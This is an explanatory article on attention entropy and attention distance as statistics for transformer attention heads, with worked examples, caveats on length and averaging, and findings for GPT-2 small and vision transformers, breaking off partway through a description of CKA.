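# Attention entropy and attention distance as descriptors of attention heads

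## What do attention entropy and attention distance measure?

Attention entropy and attention distance are summary statistics for the attention heads of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's large language models and many image and video models. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention over the input. Attention distance measures how far that attention lands from the current word or image patch. Researchers compute both for every head in a model, plot them layer by layer, and use the plot as a first description of how the model handles its input.

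### Heads, queries, keys and rows

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image model can work on patches of a picture in the same way. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into small square patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were the words of a sentence. Both kinds of model keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token or patch, and each layer updates that vector in turn.

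The two main parts of a transformer layer are a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the original transformer on attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between token positions, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory of data flow in language models on this fact. People who want to know where a model gets its information therefore tend to start with the attention weights.

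Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, each called a head. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI language model analyzed in Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Llama-3-8B, one of two models studied in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all.

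For every position i, a head multiplies the position's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Informally, as *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) explains it, the query stands for the information a position needs, the key is the label against which the head checks queries, and the value is the information that goes into the output. The head scores each pair of positions by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of d, the length of those two vectors:

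sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores for one query into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

These weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, and the layer combines it with the outputs of the other heads.

Researchers also use "query" and "key" for the positions themselves. The query is the position that attends, and a key is a position it can attend to. The weights that one query gives to all its keys form an attention row. The row sums to one, so both measures treat it as a probability distribution.

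Most language models predict text from left to right, so a token must not have access to the tokens after it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The third token then has three keys (itself and the two earlier tokens), and the hundredth has a hundred. Image transformers like those Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced have no such mask, so every patch can attend to every patch, including itself.

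### The two formulas, and one row by hand

Write pⱼ for the weight that a query at position i gives to key j. The entropy of the row is Shannon's formula from information theory:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

A key with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. H is zero when a single key has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n available keys share the weight equally. Some researchers divide H by ln n to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

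Entropy in nats is easier to picture after taking its exponential. The result, exp(H), is the effective support, or the number of equally weighted keys that would give the same entropy. A row with an entropy of 1 nat is about as spread out as an even split over 2.7 keys, and a row with 4 nats is about as spread out as an even split over 55.

For text, the attention distance of the row is the average number of tokens between query and key, with the attention weights as the weights of the average:

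D = Σⱼ pⱼ |i − j|

Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", with each word as one token, and suppose that a head at the sixth token, "mat", gives half its attention to the first word and a quarter each to "on" and "the". (A softmax never gives an exact zero to an available key, so the zeros here are rounded.)

| Key | Distance from "mat" | Weight p | p × distance | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
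| The | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.347 |
| cat | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| the | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| mat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | 3.25 | 1.04 |

So D is 3.25 tokens and H is 1.04 nats. The effective support is exp(1.04), or 2.8 tokens, a little under three because the three keys have unequal shares. Because D is a mean, it can fall between words that get no attention, as it does here with "cat" and "sat", which are four and three tokens back.

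Either measure can change while the other stays the same. Swapping the weights of "The" and "mat" in the row leaves the entropy at 1.04 nats but reduces the distance to 0.75 tokens. Giving "sat" a weight of 0.75 and "cat" the other 0.25 produces the original distance of 3.25 tokens, but an entropy of only 0.56 nats. Entropy depends on the sizes of the weights, not on which keys hold them. As *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes, low entropy does not identify the attended content or imply that the model does its task better.

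For images the distance formula needs one change. The model receives the patches as a single sequence, row after row, so on a grid eight patches wide a patch and its neighbour directly below are eight steps apart in the sequence. Counting steps would make them look distant. Researchers use the straight-line distance in the picture instead:

D = Σⱼ pⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where xᵢ is the place of patch i on the grid. The unit varies from paper to paper. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured in pixels. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, divided by the diagonal of the grid, so that 1 is the distance between opposite corners. Their smaller images were 32 pixels wide, in patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A patch in the top-left corner and another patch three rows down and four columns across are then 5 patches apart, or 20 pixels,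 or 0.51 of the diagonal.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez also dropped the classification token from each row and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Many image transformers add this extra token to collect information about the whole picture. It has no position on the grid, so its distance from other tokens is undefined.

It helps to report attention entropy and attention distance together because each can distinguish heads that look alike on the other measure. A head with a short attention distance may focus on a single neighbouring patch, much like a small filter in a convolutional network (an older type of image model whose early layers combine only nearby pixels), or it may spread its weight over many nearby patches. Entropy distinguishes these two cases. A head with low entropy may focus on a neighbouring patch or on one across the picture, and attention distance shows which.

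### From rows to one number per head

A trained model produces too many rows to read. Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences averaging about 28 tokens, which gives about 280,000 rows per head and about 40 million for the model. Researchers usually compute the entropy and distance of every row, then average each over all queries and inputs to get one entropy and one distance per head.

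The entropy of a head depends on whether its attention matrices are averaged before or after entropy is computed. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns against averaging first, since that gives the entropy of a blend of rows that no single query had.

Vig and Belinkov defined attention distance as the sum of attention-weighted distances over all token pairs in the corpus, divided by the total attention. This equals the plain average over rows if every row sums to one. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, so their rows did not sum to one, and queries with more attention on the remaining tokens counted for more.

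Researchers then plot the averages against depth. Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed distances for 128 images and drew one dot per head, with the layer on the horizontal axis and the mean distance on the vertical, so each column of dots shows how much the heads in that layer differ. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged over 5,000 images and plotted the heads of the two lowest and two highest layers in order of distance. Vig and Belinkov used a heatmap with a row for each layer and a cell for each head. A single line of layer means is also an option, and is easy to read but hides the differences within a layer.

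### Five textbook patterns

Certain idealised heads come up again and again as reference points:

- A self head gives nearly all its attention to the query's own position.
- A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the query, as head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small does.
- A uniform head gives every available key about the same weight.
- A first-token head puts most of its attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is (the commonest form of an attention sink).
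- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. It can find "sat" only because the previous-token head has already copied information about the preceding token, "cat", into the position of "sat".

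Most real heads fit these patterns less neatly. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses simple cut-offs to sort the 100 heads of one language model into 3 previous-token heads, 2 self heads, 2 sharp heads (entropy below 1 nat), 7 broad heads (above 4 nats) and 86 "general" heads. Different cut-offs would reclassify some of them, but the named patterns are best treated as reference points, with most heads somewhere between them.

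### Where the measures came from

Researchers used attention entropy before they applied it to transformers. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) studied German-to-English translation using a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, with an added attention mechanism. For each English word the network produced, attention gave a set of weights over the German words. Many people read those weights as a word alignment, a list of which German word each English word translates. An alignment normally links a word to one source word (the average was 1.1 for nouns and 1.2 for verbs), but attention often covered several. Ghader and Monz used the entropy of the weights to measure how widely the attention was spread.

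Verbs had higher attention entropy than nouns, which had some of the lowest. Yet the network predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average, and entropy had little correlation with prediction error for verbs. Diffuse attention was evidently not a defect for verbs, since the network used other parts of the sentence to translate them.

Vig and Belinkov applied Ghader and Monz's entropy formula to the heads of GPT-2 small and also measured attention distance in tokens. They tested an earlier idea that deeper layers capture longer-range relationships. Their results supported it and showed large differences between heads. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) instead cites a 2019 paper by Clark and colleagues as the prior use of the entropy measure.

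A year later, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied attention distance to images. They compared it to the receptive field in a convolutional network, which is the area of the picture that can affect a given unit. The designer of a convolutional network fixes that area for each layer, but a vision transformer can attend across the whole picture from its first layer. Attention distance gives an idea of how much of that range the trained model uses.

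### Why researchers use them

Researchers use attention entropy and attention distance mostly because they are easy to compute. Running the model on some inputs produces every attention row, and both measures are calculated from those rows. Vig and Belinkov made the comparison with probing, in which a researcher trains a separate classifier to find out what information a layer's vectors contain. Probing needs labelled data and a decision about what to look for. A score designed for one kind of head also takes some preparation. To find induction heads, the 2024 study of Llama-3-8B ran the model on random sequences with repeats and measured how much attention went to the token after each earlier match. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more. Entropy and distance can describe the other 97% as well, without a prior guess about what those heads do.

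Interventions take much more computation. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) ranked the 384 heads of several video transformers by how much the models' accuracy depended on them. In each of 3,000 trials, they ablated a random quarter of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then extracted the video features again and trained a new classifier on them. They then tested ten head properties that need less computation as predictors of the ranking, including two attention distances, one across the picture and one across time.

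The measures also carry over from one kind of data to another with little change. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses attention entropy to help separate types of head in models of protein sequences, and *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) tracks local and global attention through the layers of image models that gained extra layers during training. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) plots entropy by layer for three language models on 11 tasks, finds much the same curve each time, and presents this as evidence that depends little on the task or the model. That claim needs some care, because a researcher can compute entropy without choosing a task but still has to run some text or images through the model, and the attention rows depend on that input.

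## How do sequence length, averaging and the type of attention change the numbers?

An attention entropy of 5 nats can describe a very diffuse head or a fairly focused one, depending on the length of the input. How to interpret an attention distance of 100 tokens also depends on input length. In a longer text, a head has more keys to spread its attention over, and some of them are farther away. Both numbers also depend on what a researcher averages first, and several published quantities called "attention entropy" don't use the usual formula. Some newer kinds of attention don't fit the formulas.

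### What a uniform head scores

A useful yardstick is the uniform head. Under a causal mask, the query at position i has i keys, at distances 0, 1, 2 and so on up to i − 1. Its row therefore has an entropy of ln i and a mean distance of (i − 1)/2. Averaging over all n positions in a text gives the two uniform baselines:

mean distance = (n − 1)/4

mean entropy = (ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln n)/n = ln(n!)/n

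For long texts, the entropy of a uniform head is close to ln n − 1, so its effective support is about 37% of the text. The support is well below 100% because early queries have few keys.

| Input | Mean distance of a uniform head | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 28 tokens, causal mask | 6.75 tokens | 2.42 nats |
| 1,024 tokens, causal mask | 256 tokens | 5.94 nats |
| 8,192 tokens, causal mask | 2,048 tokens | 8.01 nats |
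| 1,024 tokens, no mask | 341 tokens | 6.93 nats |
| 14 × 14 patches, no mask | 7.3 patches | 5.28 nats |

Vig and Belinkov used sentences that averaged about 28 tokens, so no head in their study could have had an entropy of 5 nats on a typical sentence. A distance of 100 tokens is short for a text of 1,024 tokens, but in a text of 256 tokens the uniform baseline is only 64, so a head with a distance of 100 must give extra weight to the beginning of the text.

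A picture 224 pixels wide cut into 16-pixel patches gives the 14 by 14 grid in the table. The mean distance between two patches, counting each patch's zero distance to itself, is 7.28 patches, or about 116 pixels. A uniform head has a mean distance of 5.4 patches from one of the four central patches and 10.1 from a corner patch, because all the other patches lie to one side of the corner.

Edges have the opposite effect on a local head. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the query's own patch and all patches touching it. An interior query attends to nine patches, with a mean distance of 1.07 and an entropy of 2.20 nats. A corner query attends to only four, so the mean distance falls to 0.85 and the entropy to 1.39 nats. On a 14 by 14 grid, 52 of the 196 patches lie on the border, so the edges visibly lower both averages.

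Santiago Toledo and Martínez divided distances by the diagonal of the grid, which makes the baseline for uniform attention nearly the same across grid sizes (0.42 for 8 by 8 patches and 0.40 for 14 by 14). But a head that always attends exactly one patch away scores 0.10 on the smaller grid and 0.05 on the larger one. Dividing by the diagonal therefore suits heads whose reach grows with the grid, but it makes a head with a fixed reach look more local on a larger grid.

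### Does normalised entropy solve the length problem?

Normalised entropy has the same weakness. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a study of how individual tokens contribute to reinforcement learning, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide entropy by ln n and state that this removes its mechanical growth with context length. This is true of a head that spreads its attention over all available tokens. But a head that always spreads evenly over 4 tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, in any text with at least 4 keys, so its normalised entropy falls as the text gets longer.

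The table compares three heads with 64 and with 4,096 available keys. The last column gives ln n − H, the difference in nats between the entropy of a uniform row and the row's actual entropy.

| The head spreads evenly over | Entropy H | H / ln n | ln n − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.33 → 0.17 | 2.77 → 6.93 |
| the square root of the number of keys (8 → 64) | 2.08 → 4.16 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 2.08 → 4.16 |
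| half the keys (32 → 2,048) | 3.47 → 7.62 | 0.83 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.69 |

Each column is constant for only one head. Raw entropy stays constant if the head uses a fixed number of keys, and ln n − H stays constant if it uses a fixed fraction of them. Normalised entropy stays constant if the effective support grows as a fixed power of the number of keys, which would be a rather odd pattern. Researchers who report only the normalised value are assuming this growth, probably unintentionally.

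*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* studies a transformer that groups the columns of a table into blocks and attends between the blocks. One head in the first layer had a normalised entropy of 0.22 on both of the study's datasets, although the paper's formula gives 4 blocks for one dataset and 35 for the other. If the normalisation divides by the logarithm of the number of blocks, as is usual, the head's attention was concentrated on both datasets, with an effective support of 1.4 blocks out of 4 on one and 2.2 out of 35 on the other.

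With a causal mask, the first token has only one key, so its entropy and maximum entropy are both zero and their ratio is undefined. Researchers have to either leave that token out or assign the ratio a value.

### Top-k, fixed windows and Rényi entropy

Other ways to handle length change the measure itself. Top-k entropy keeps only the k largest weights in a row, rescales them to sum to one and takes the entropy of the result, which can't exceed ln k. A fixed window keeps the most recent w keys instead and rescales in the same way. Rényi entropy of order 2 keeps every key but makes small weights count for less:

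H₂ = −ln Σⱼ pⱼ²

When a row spreads evenly over k keys, H₂ equals ln k, just like Shannon entropy. The two differ when some weights are much larger than others. Take a head that gives half its attention to one key and spreads the other half evenly over all the rest. Its effective support depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Effective support, 64 keys | Effective support, 4,096 keys |
|---|---|---|
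| Shannon entropy | 15.9 | 128 |
| Shannon entropy of the top 10 weights | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Rényi entropy of order 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

As the sequence gets longer, the Shannon value grows because the thinly spread half of the attention covers more keys. The top-10 value shrinks because that half becomes too thin to appear among the ten largest weights. Rényi entropy hardly changes. For a window of the last 10 tokens, the value depends on where the favoured key is. If the key is outside the window, the attention is spread evenly over 10 keys, and the effective support is 10 at any length.

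Top-k entropy and entropy over a fixed window both hold the number of keys constant, but top-k discards the tail of the distribution and the window discards distant keys. Rényi entropy stays steady as the sequence grows if a few keys dominate the head's attention. It does not correct for length in general, because a uniform head over n keys still scores ln n.

A result is more convincing when it holds under different measures. Li and colleagues sorted the tokens of each response by normalised entropy and found that the groups with the highest and lowest values stayed apart during training. Raw, top-k and fixed-position variants of entropy gave qualitatively similar results. Their distance results varied more with the definition. Under normalised entropy, the tokens with the most concentrated attention even attended slightly farther back than the rest. This may be partly arithmetic, because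 a token late in a response has more keys, which lowers its normalised entropy for a given effective support and also gives it more distant keys to attend to.

The safest comparison gives every row the same number of keys, so no correction is needed. Researchers can do this by cutting all texts to one length and comparing queries at the same position. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) partly did this by taking entropy only at the last token of each text. It compared different models on the same texts, so the lengths matched across models.

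### Averaging before or after taking entropy

Averaging attention rows before computing entropy can make a focused head look like one that splits its attention. Suppose a head attends only to token A on one input and only to token B on another. Each row has an entropy of zero, so the mean entropy is zero. The average of the two rows gives half the weight to A and half to B, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

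Averaging attention rows and then computing the entropy gives a value at least as large as computing each row's entropy and then averaging. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because entropy is a concave function of the weights. The two values are equal only if all the rows are identical.

The difference between the entropy after averaging and the mean entropy is zero for a head that has the same row on every input, and it grows as the head's target changes from input to input. A mean entropy near zero and a high entropy after averaging together indicate a focused head that picks its key by content, which neither number shows alone.

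Averaging over heads has the same effect. In a layer of 12 heads, each of which attends to a different single token, every head has an entropy of zero. The average of their 12 rows is an even spread over 12 tokens, with an entropy of ln 12, or 2.48 nats. Averaging over heads can add at most the logarithm of the number of heads, so with 32 heads the limit is 3.47 nats. Li and colleagues averaged over heads before taking entropy, so a high value for a token can mean that single heads spread their attention widely, that different heads attend to different tokens, or both. Their measure is a reasonable way to describe how a whole layer gathers information for a token, but it can't be compared with an average of the entropies of single heads.

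Even in the standard order, with entropy computed first and averaged second, the effective support can be misleading. If a head attends evenly to 2 keys for half its queries and to 200 for the other half, its mean entropy is 3.00 nats, which corresponds to 20 keys, although no row has a support near 20. The exponential of a mean entropy is the geometric mean of the supports, whereas their arithmetic mean here is 101. A histogram of row entropies would show the two groups.

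Attention distance is simpler to average than entropy because it is linear in the attention weights. For a given query position, averaging the rows before computing the distance gives the same result as averaging the distances afterwards. Weighting still matters when texts differ in length. For a uniform head and two texts of 100 and 1,000 tokens, averaging within each text and then across texts gives a distance of 137 tokens. Pooling all the queries gives 229, because ten in every eleven queries come from the longer text. The uniform baseline should therefore use the same texts and weighting as the head being measured.

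### Different quantities called attention entropy

Attention entropy is usually the mean entropy of the rows of the attention matrix, which has a row for each query and a column for each key. In *Value Residual Learning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the term for the entropy of the column sums, rescaled to sum to one. They average the attention each token receives from all queries, call this the token's importance, and take the entropy of the rescaled importances.

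The two can rank heads in opposite orders, as these values for a text of 1,024 tokens show:

| Head | Mean entropy of the rows | Entropy of the column sums |
|---|---|---|
| Self head | 0 | 6.93 |
| Uniform head | 5.94 | about 6.5 |
| First-token head | 0 | 0 |

In a self head, each token attends only to itself, so each row has zero entropy. Each token also receives the same amount of attention, so the column sums have the highest possible entropy. The uniform head has lower column entropy because early tokens receive attention from more queries than late ones do. Column entropy is a sensible way to detect a few tokens that attract most of the attention, which is what Zhou and colleagues wanted to study, but it does not measure how widely a head spreads its attention.

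Read literally, the index in their printed formula sums each query's own row, which would give every token the same importance. The text also associates higher entropy with more clustering, but under the formula, clustering lowers entropy. Anyone reusing the measure should check whether higher values in a plot mean more clustering or less.

A second softmax causes a different problem in work by Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*. They studied whether the spread of attention affects gender bias in text classifiers, with an entropy procedure that they credit to a 2022 paper by Attanasio and colleagues. It has four steps:

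1. Average the attention weights over all heads in a layer.
2. Apply a softmax to the averaged weights.
3. Take the entropy of each row and average over the tokens of the sentence.
4. Add up the results for all layers.

The softmax in step 2 is unnecessary, because an average of rows that sum to one also sums to one. It also flattens the row almost completely, because a softmax depends on the differences between its inputs, and attention weights can differ by at most 1. For example, a row over 20 tokens with all its weight on one token has an entropy of zero. The softmax turns the weight of 1 into e/(e + 19), or 0.125, and each zero into 1/(e + 19), or 0.046. The new row has an entropy of 2.95 nats, close to the maximum of 3.00 for 20 tokens.

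By this formula, the entropies of the most concentrated and most diffuse rows in a 20-token sentence differ by 0.04 nats, or about 1.4%. Adding one token raises the maximum entropy by 0.05 nats, so attention entropy depends almost entirely on sentence length.

The main finding of Zayed and colleagues probably still holds. They changed the spread of attention after training by multiplying all scores by a factor β before the ordinary softmax, where a β below 1 spreads attention and a β above 1 concentrates it. They chose β by a fairness score on validation data, subject to a limit on lost accuracy, without using the entropy formula. On a dataset of tweets, the best value was 0.5 for BERT and 4 for RoBERTa, which supports their claim that wider attention makes some models fairer and others less fair. However, the size of an entropy change calculated with the printed formula is a poor measure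 of how much the attention changed.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, start from Rényi entropy but average something else under the name HeadEntropy. They wanted to know how easily further training would change a head's attention. If the score of key j rises slightly, its weight rises at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). Adding this up over all keys gives

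Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ² = 1 − exp(−H₂)

The result is 0 for a row with a single key and 1 − 1/k for an even spread over k keys. It levels off quickly as k grows, from 0.75 for 4 keys to 0.99 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000. The measure is therefore fairly insensitive to length when there are many keys, which is useful for a study whose average contexts ran from 26 tokens (a uniform value of 0.96) to 1,242 (0.999). However, it also hardly separates a broad head from a very broad one.

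An average of these values can't be converted back into an average entropy either. If half of a head's rows put all their attention on a single key and the other half spread it evenly over 100, the average is 0.495, the same as for an even spread over about 2 keys. The mean Shannon entropy of those rows equals that of an even spread over 10 keys.

### Sliding windows, negative weights and state-space models

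Some language models use a sliding window in some of their layers, so that a token can attend only to the last w tokens, counting itself. The distance in such a layer cannot exceed w − 1, and a uniform head has a mean distance of at most (w − 1)/2. For a window of 512 tokens, that maximum mean is 255.5 tokens, however long the text is. In a layer without a window, a uniform head has a mean distance of 2,048 tokens on a text of 8,192 tokens. If a model alternates between the two kinds of layer, a plot of distance against depth will zigzag even if every head is uniform. Each layer therefore needs its own baseline for distance, and also for entropy, because a 512-token window limits entropy to ln 512, or 6.24 nats.

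Negative weights are harder to deal with. Kobyzev and colleagues compared standard attention with three alternatives meant to reduce the attention that goes to uninformative tokens such as punctuation:

- Cog attention applies the softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores their signs.
- Differential attention computes two softmax rows and subtracts a multiple of one from the other.
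- Integral attention, their own proposal, averages several sets of scores and then applies one softmax.

Integral attention has positive weights that sum to one, so the usual formulas apply. Cog and differential attention can have negative weights, which have no real logarithm, so the entropy of a row that contains them is undefined until someone chooses how to convert the row into a distribution.

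Kobyzev and colleagues subtracted the smallest weight in the row from all the weights, then divided by the new sum. This can make a concentrated row look almost uniform. Suppose a row has 100 keys, one with a weight of 1.0, one with −0.1 and 98 with zero. Subtracting the minimum raises each of the 98 zero weights to 0.1, and together they outweigh the key that had the largest weight. The entropy is then 4.45 nats, close to the maximum of 4.61. Taking absolute values and rescaling instead gives an entropy of 0.30 nats.

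In Kobyzev and colleagues' models with 125 million parameters, Cog and differential attention had the highest entropy and standard attention the lowest, with integral attention in between in most layers. The researchers interpreted the high values as a more even spread of attention. But subtracting the minimum raises every weight in a row that contains a negative weight, while it hardly changes a long row of positive weights, because the smallest is close to zero. Averaged over layers, 50% of the heads with Cog attention and 41% of those with differential attention gave a negative weight to the token that marks the start of the text. Some of the difference in entropy may therefore come from the conversion. The comparison between standard and integral attention does not have this problem.

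Distance fails more obviously, because negative weights can make it negative. A row with a weight of 1.2 on the previous token and −0.2 on a token 100 positions back sums to one, but the formula gives a distance of −18.8 tokens. Taking absolute values and renormalizing the weights gives 15.1 tokens. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but only the second result can be interpreted as a distance.

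State-space models such as Mamba have no attention weights to begin with. They process a text one token at a time and store what they need in a hidden state of fixed size. In simplified form, each channel (one coordinate of the token vectors) updates its state h and computes its output y as follows:

hₗ = Aₗ hₗ₋₁ + Bₗ xₗ

yₗ = Cₗ hₗ

The state starts at zero, so the output at the second token is y₂ = C₂A₂B₁x₁ + C₂B₂x₂. The factor C₂A₂B₁ determines how much the first token contributes to the output at the second, much as an attention weight would. The corresponding factors for all pairs of tokens form a matrix that resembles an attention matrix, although the model never computes it.

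*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) used this reconstruction to look for attention sinks in a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters. Each entry of the matrix is a product of three terms: a match between the two tokens that resembles a query-key product, a step size that depends on the earlier token, and a decay that gets stronger with every token in between. The match can be negative, and the rows need not sum to one, so computing entropy and distance requires the same kind of extra choice as it does for differential attention. The distance also partly reflects the built-in decay.

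Mamba also has no natural counterpart to a head. The reconstruction gives one matrix for each of the 4,096 channels in a layer, of which Nguyen and colleagues sampled 200. Averaging over channels first causes the problem described above for heads, on a much larger scale. A plot of a Mamba model next to a transformer can compare the general shape of the two curves, but a difference of one nat between them has no clear meaning.

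### Tokens are not a fixed unit

In language models, attention distance in tokens depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word and another uses 2, a head that attends 10 words back has a distance of 13 tokens in one model and 20 in the other. The difference can be larger between languages, because many tokenizers split words into more pieces in languages that were rare in their training text.

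Tokenization also changes entropy. If a tokenizer splits a word into three pieces and a head spreads its attention evenly over them, the entropy is 1.10 nats. If the word were a single token, the entropy would be zero.

Dividing by the uniform baseline helps with heads that follow words or sentences. If the text in the example has 100 words, the uniform distances are about 32 and 50 tokens, and the ratio is 0.4 for both models. For a previous-token head, the distance is one token in both models, but the ratio differs because the baselines differ. Converting distances to words or characters causes the same problem for these heads, so the right unit depends on what the head follows.

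When text represents a picture or a table, the distance between neighbouring cells in tokens can depend on the width of the grid. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* tested models on puzzles made of coloured grids written out as text, so larger grids took more tokens. If each cell takes one token and each row ends with a line break, the cell directly above the current one is 6 tokens back in a grid 5 cells wide and 31 tokens back in a grid 30 cells wide. A head that always attends to the cell above would appear to reach about five times as far in the larger puzzle. The three models in the study also differ in tokenizer and context length, so raw distances would not be comparable between them even on the same grid.

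## What have the two numbers shown across the layers of language and vision models?

Attention usually reaches farther in the last layers of a transformer than in the middle ones. Researchers have found this in GPT-2 small and in many image models, though some training methods remove the pattern in image models. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022. A 2026 study showed that a change in training can produce very local heads in the early layers without changing the architecture.

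### GPT-2 small

Vig and Belinkov's 2019 profile of GPT-2 small covers less than half of the model's attention because both measures exclude attention to the first token of the sentence. That token received 57% of attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. Vig and Belinkov left it out because they thought heads attended to it by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant. For entropy, they also rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. They skipped any query with more than 90% of its attention on the first token, because the small remainder would otherwise have counted as much as a full row.

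Without this filter, a head with 97% of its attention on the first token of a 28-token sentence would have a distance of about 13 tokens, twice that of a uniform head, because the first token is 13.5 tokens back on average. Heads in the earliest layers give the first token little attention, so the filtered profile covers nearly all of their attention. In the rest of the network, it covers less than 43% on average.

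Vig and Belinkov found that, with the first token left out, attention distance was longest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4. Distances were longer in layers 0 and 1 than in layers 2 to 4. Many heads in those first two layers have high entropy, and a head that spreads its attention over a whole sentence will attend to some distant tokens whether or not they matter.

Heads differed widely, even within a layer. The standard deviation of attention distance across heads was 3.6 tokens, which is large given that a head that attends uniformly has a distance of about 7 tokens on a sentence of average length.

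Entropy and distance had a correlation of 0.61 across heads, so entropy accounted for about 37% of the variance in distance. The head with the greatest distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies.

Vig and Belinkov also measured how closely attention follows grammar. They used an automatic parser to find each sentence's dependencies, which are grammatical links between two words, such as a verb and its subject. They then calculated each head's dependency alignment, the share of its attention that connects two linked tokens. Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4, where attention distances were shortest. Across all heads, the correlation between alignment and distance was −0.73.

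Linked words tend to be close together, so a head with a short reach can score well without responding to grammar. The scores in layers 2 to 4 therefore don't establish that those layers specialise in grammar. In this corpus, two adjacent tokens had a 42% chance of being linked, compared with 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. The head with the highest alignment, the previous-token head in layer 4, scored 0.42, which is what any head would get by always attending to the previous token. Vig and Belinkov also found that its attention hardly changed from one sentence to another, with a variability of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

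A correlation between attention distance and a linguistic property isn't enough to show that heads respond to the property. A fairer test would compare how well a head aligns with grammar to how well a head that attends at the same distances by position alone does.

Several heads in the deepest layers seemed to attend to tokens based on their content. One head in layer 10 attended from an acronym to the phrase it stands for, and one in layer 11 attended from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. The five heads that gave the largest share of their attention to proper nouns were all in the last three layers, while the five that gave the largest share to determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four. Names and the phrases that refer back to them can be far apart, which may partly explain why attention distances are longer in the deepest layers.

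"Long-range" attention in this study covers fairly short distances, since the average sentence had only 28 tokens. Vig and Belinkov wanted to see the analysis repeated on longer texts and on other kinds of writing, such as dialogue. *Sparse Growing Transformer* found similar entropy curves in three language models, but that result does not show whether distance also follows the same pattern in larger models and longer texts.

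### Local and global heads in image models

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted attention distance for a vision transformer with 16 heads per layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image and others attended only to small regions at or near the query. Distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

The architecture does not require any head to be local. Before training, the model has no information about which patches are next to each other, so it has to learn this from the pictures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found fewer strongly local heads in the low layers of hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processes the picture before the transformer does. They suggested that local heads in an ordinary vision transformer serve a similar function to the early layers of a convolutional network, so a hybrid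 would have less need for them.

Raghu and colleagues looked into this in 2021, mainly with models trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of about 300 million labelled images. Like Dosovitskiy and colleagues, they found both local and global heads in the two lowest layers. In the two highest layers, every head was global. They showed only these four layers, so a rise or fall in the middle of the network would not appear in their plots.

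They then compared the heads with the early layers of a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network. For this they used a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). They ran both networks on the same pictures and, for each network, made a table of how similar each pair of pictures was according to the vectors in a given layer. Call the two tables K and L, after centring them so that their average similarity is zero. If we treat each table as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

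CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

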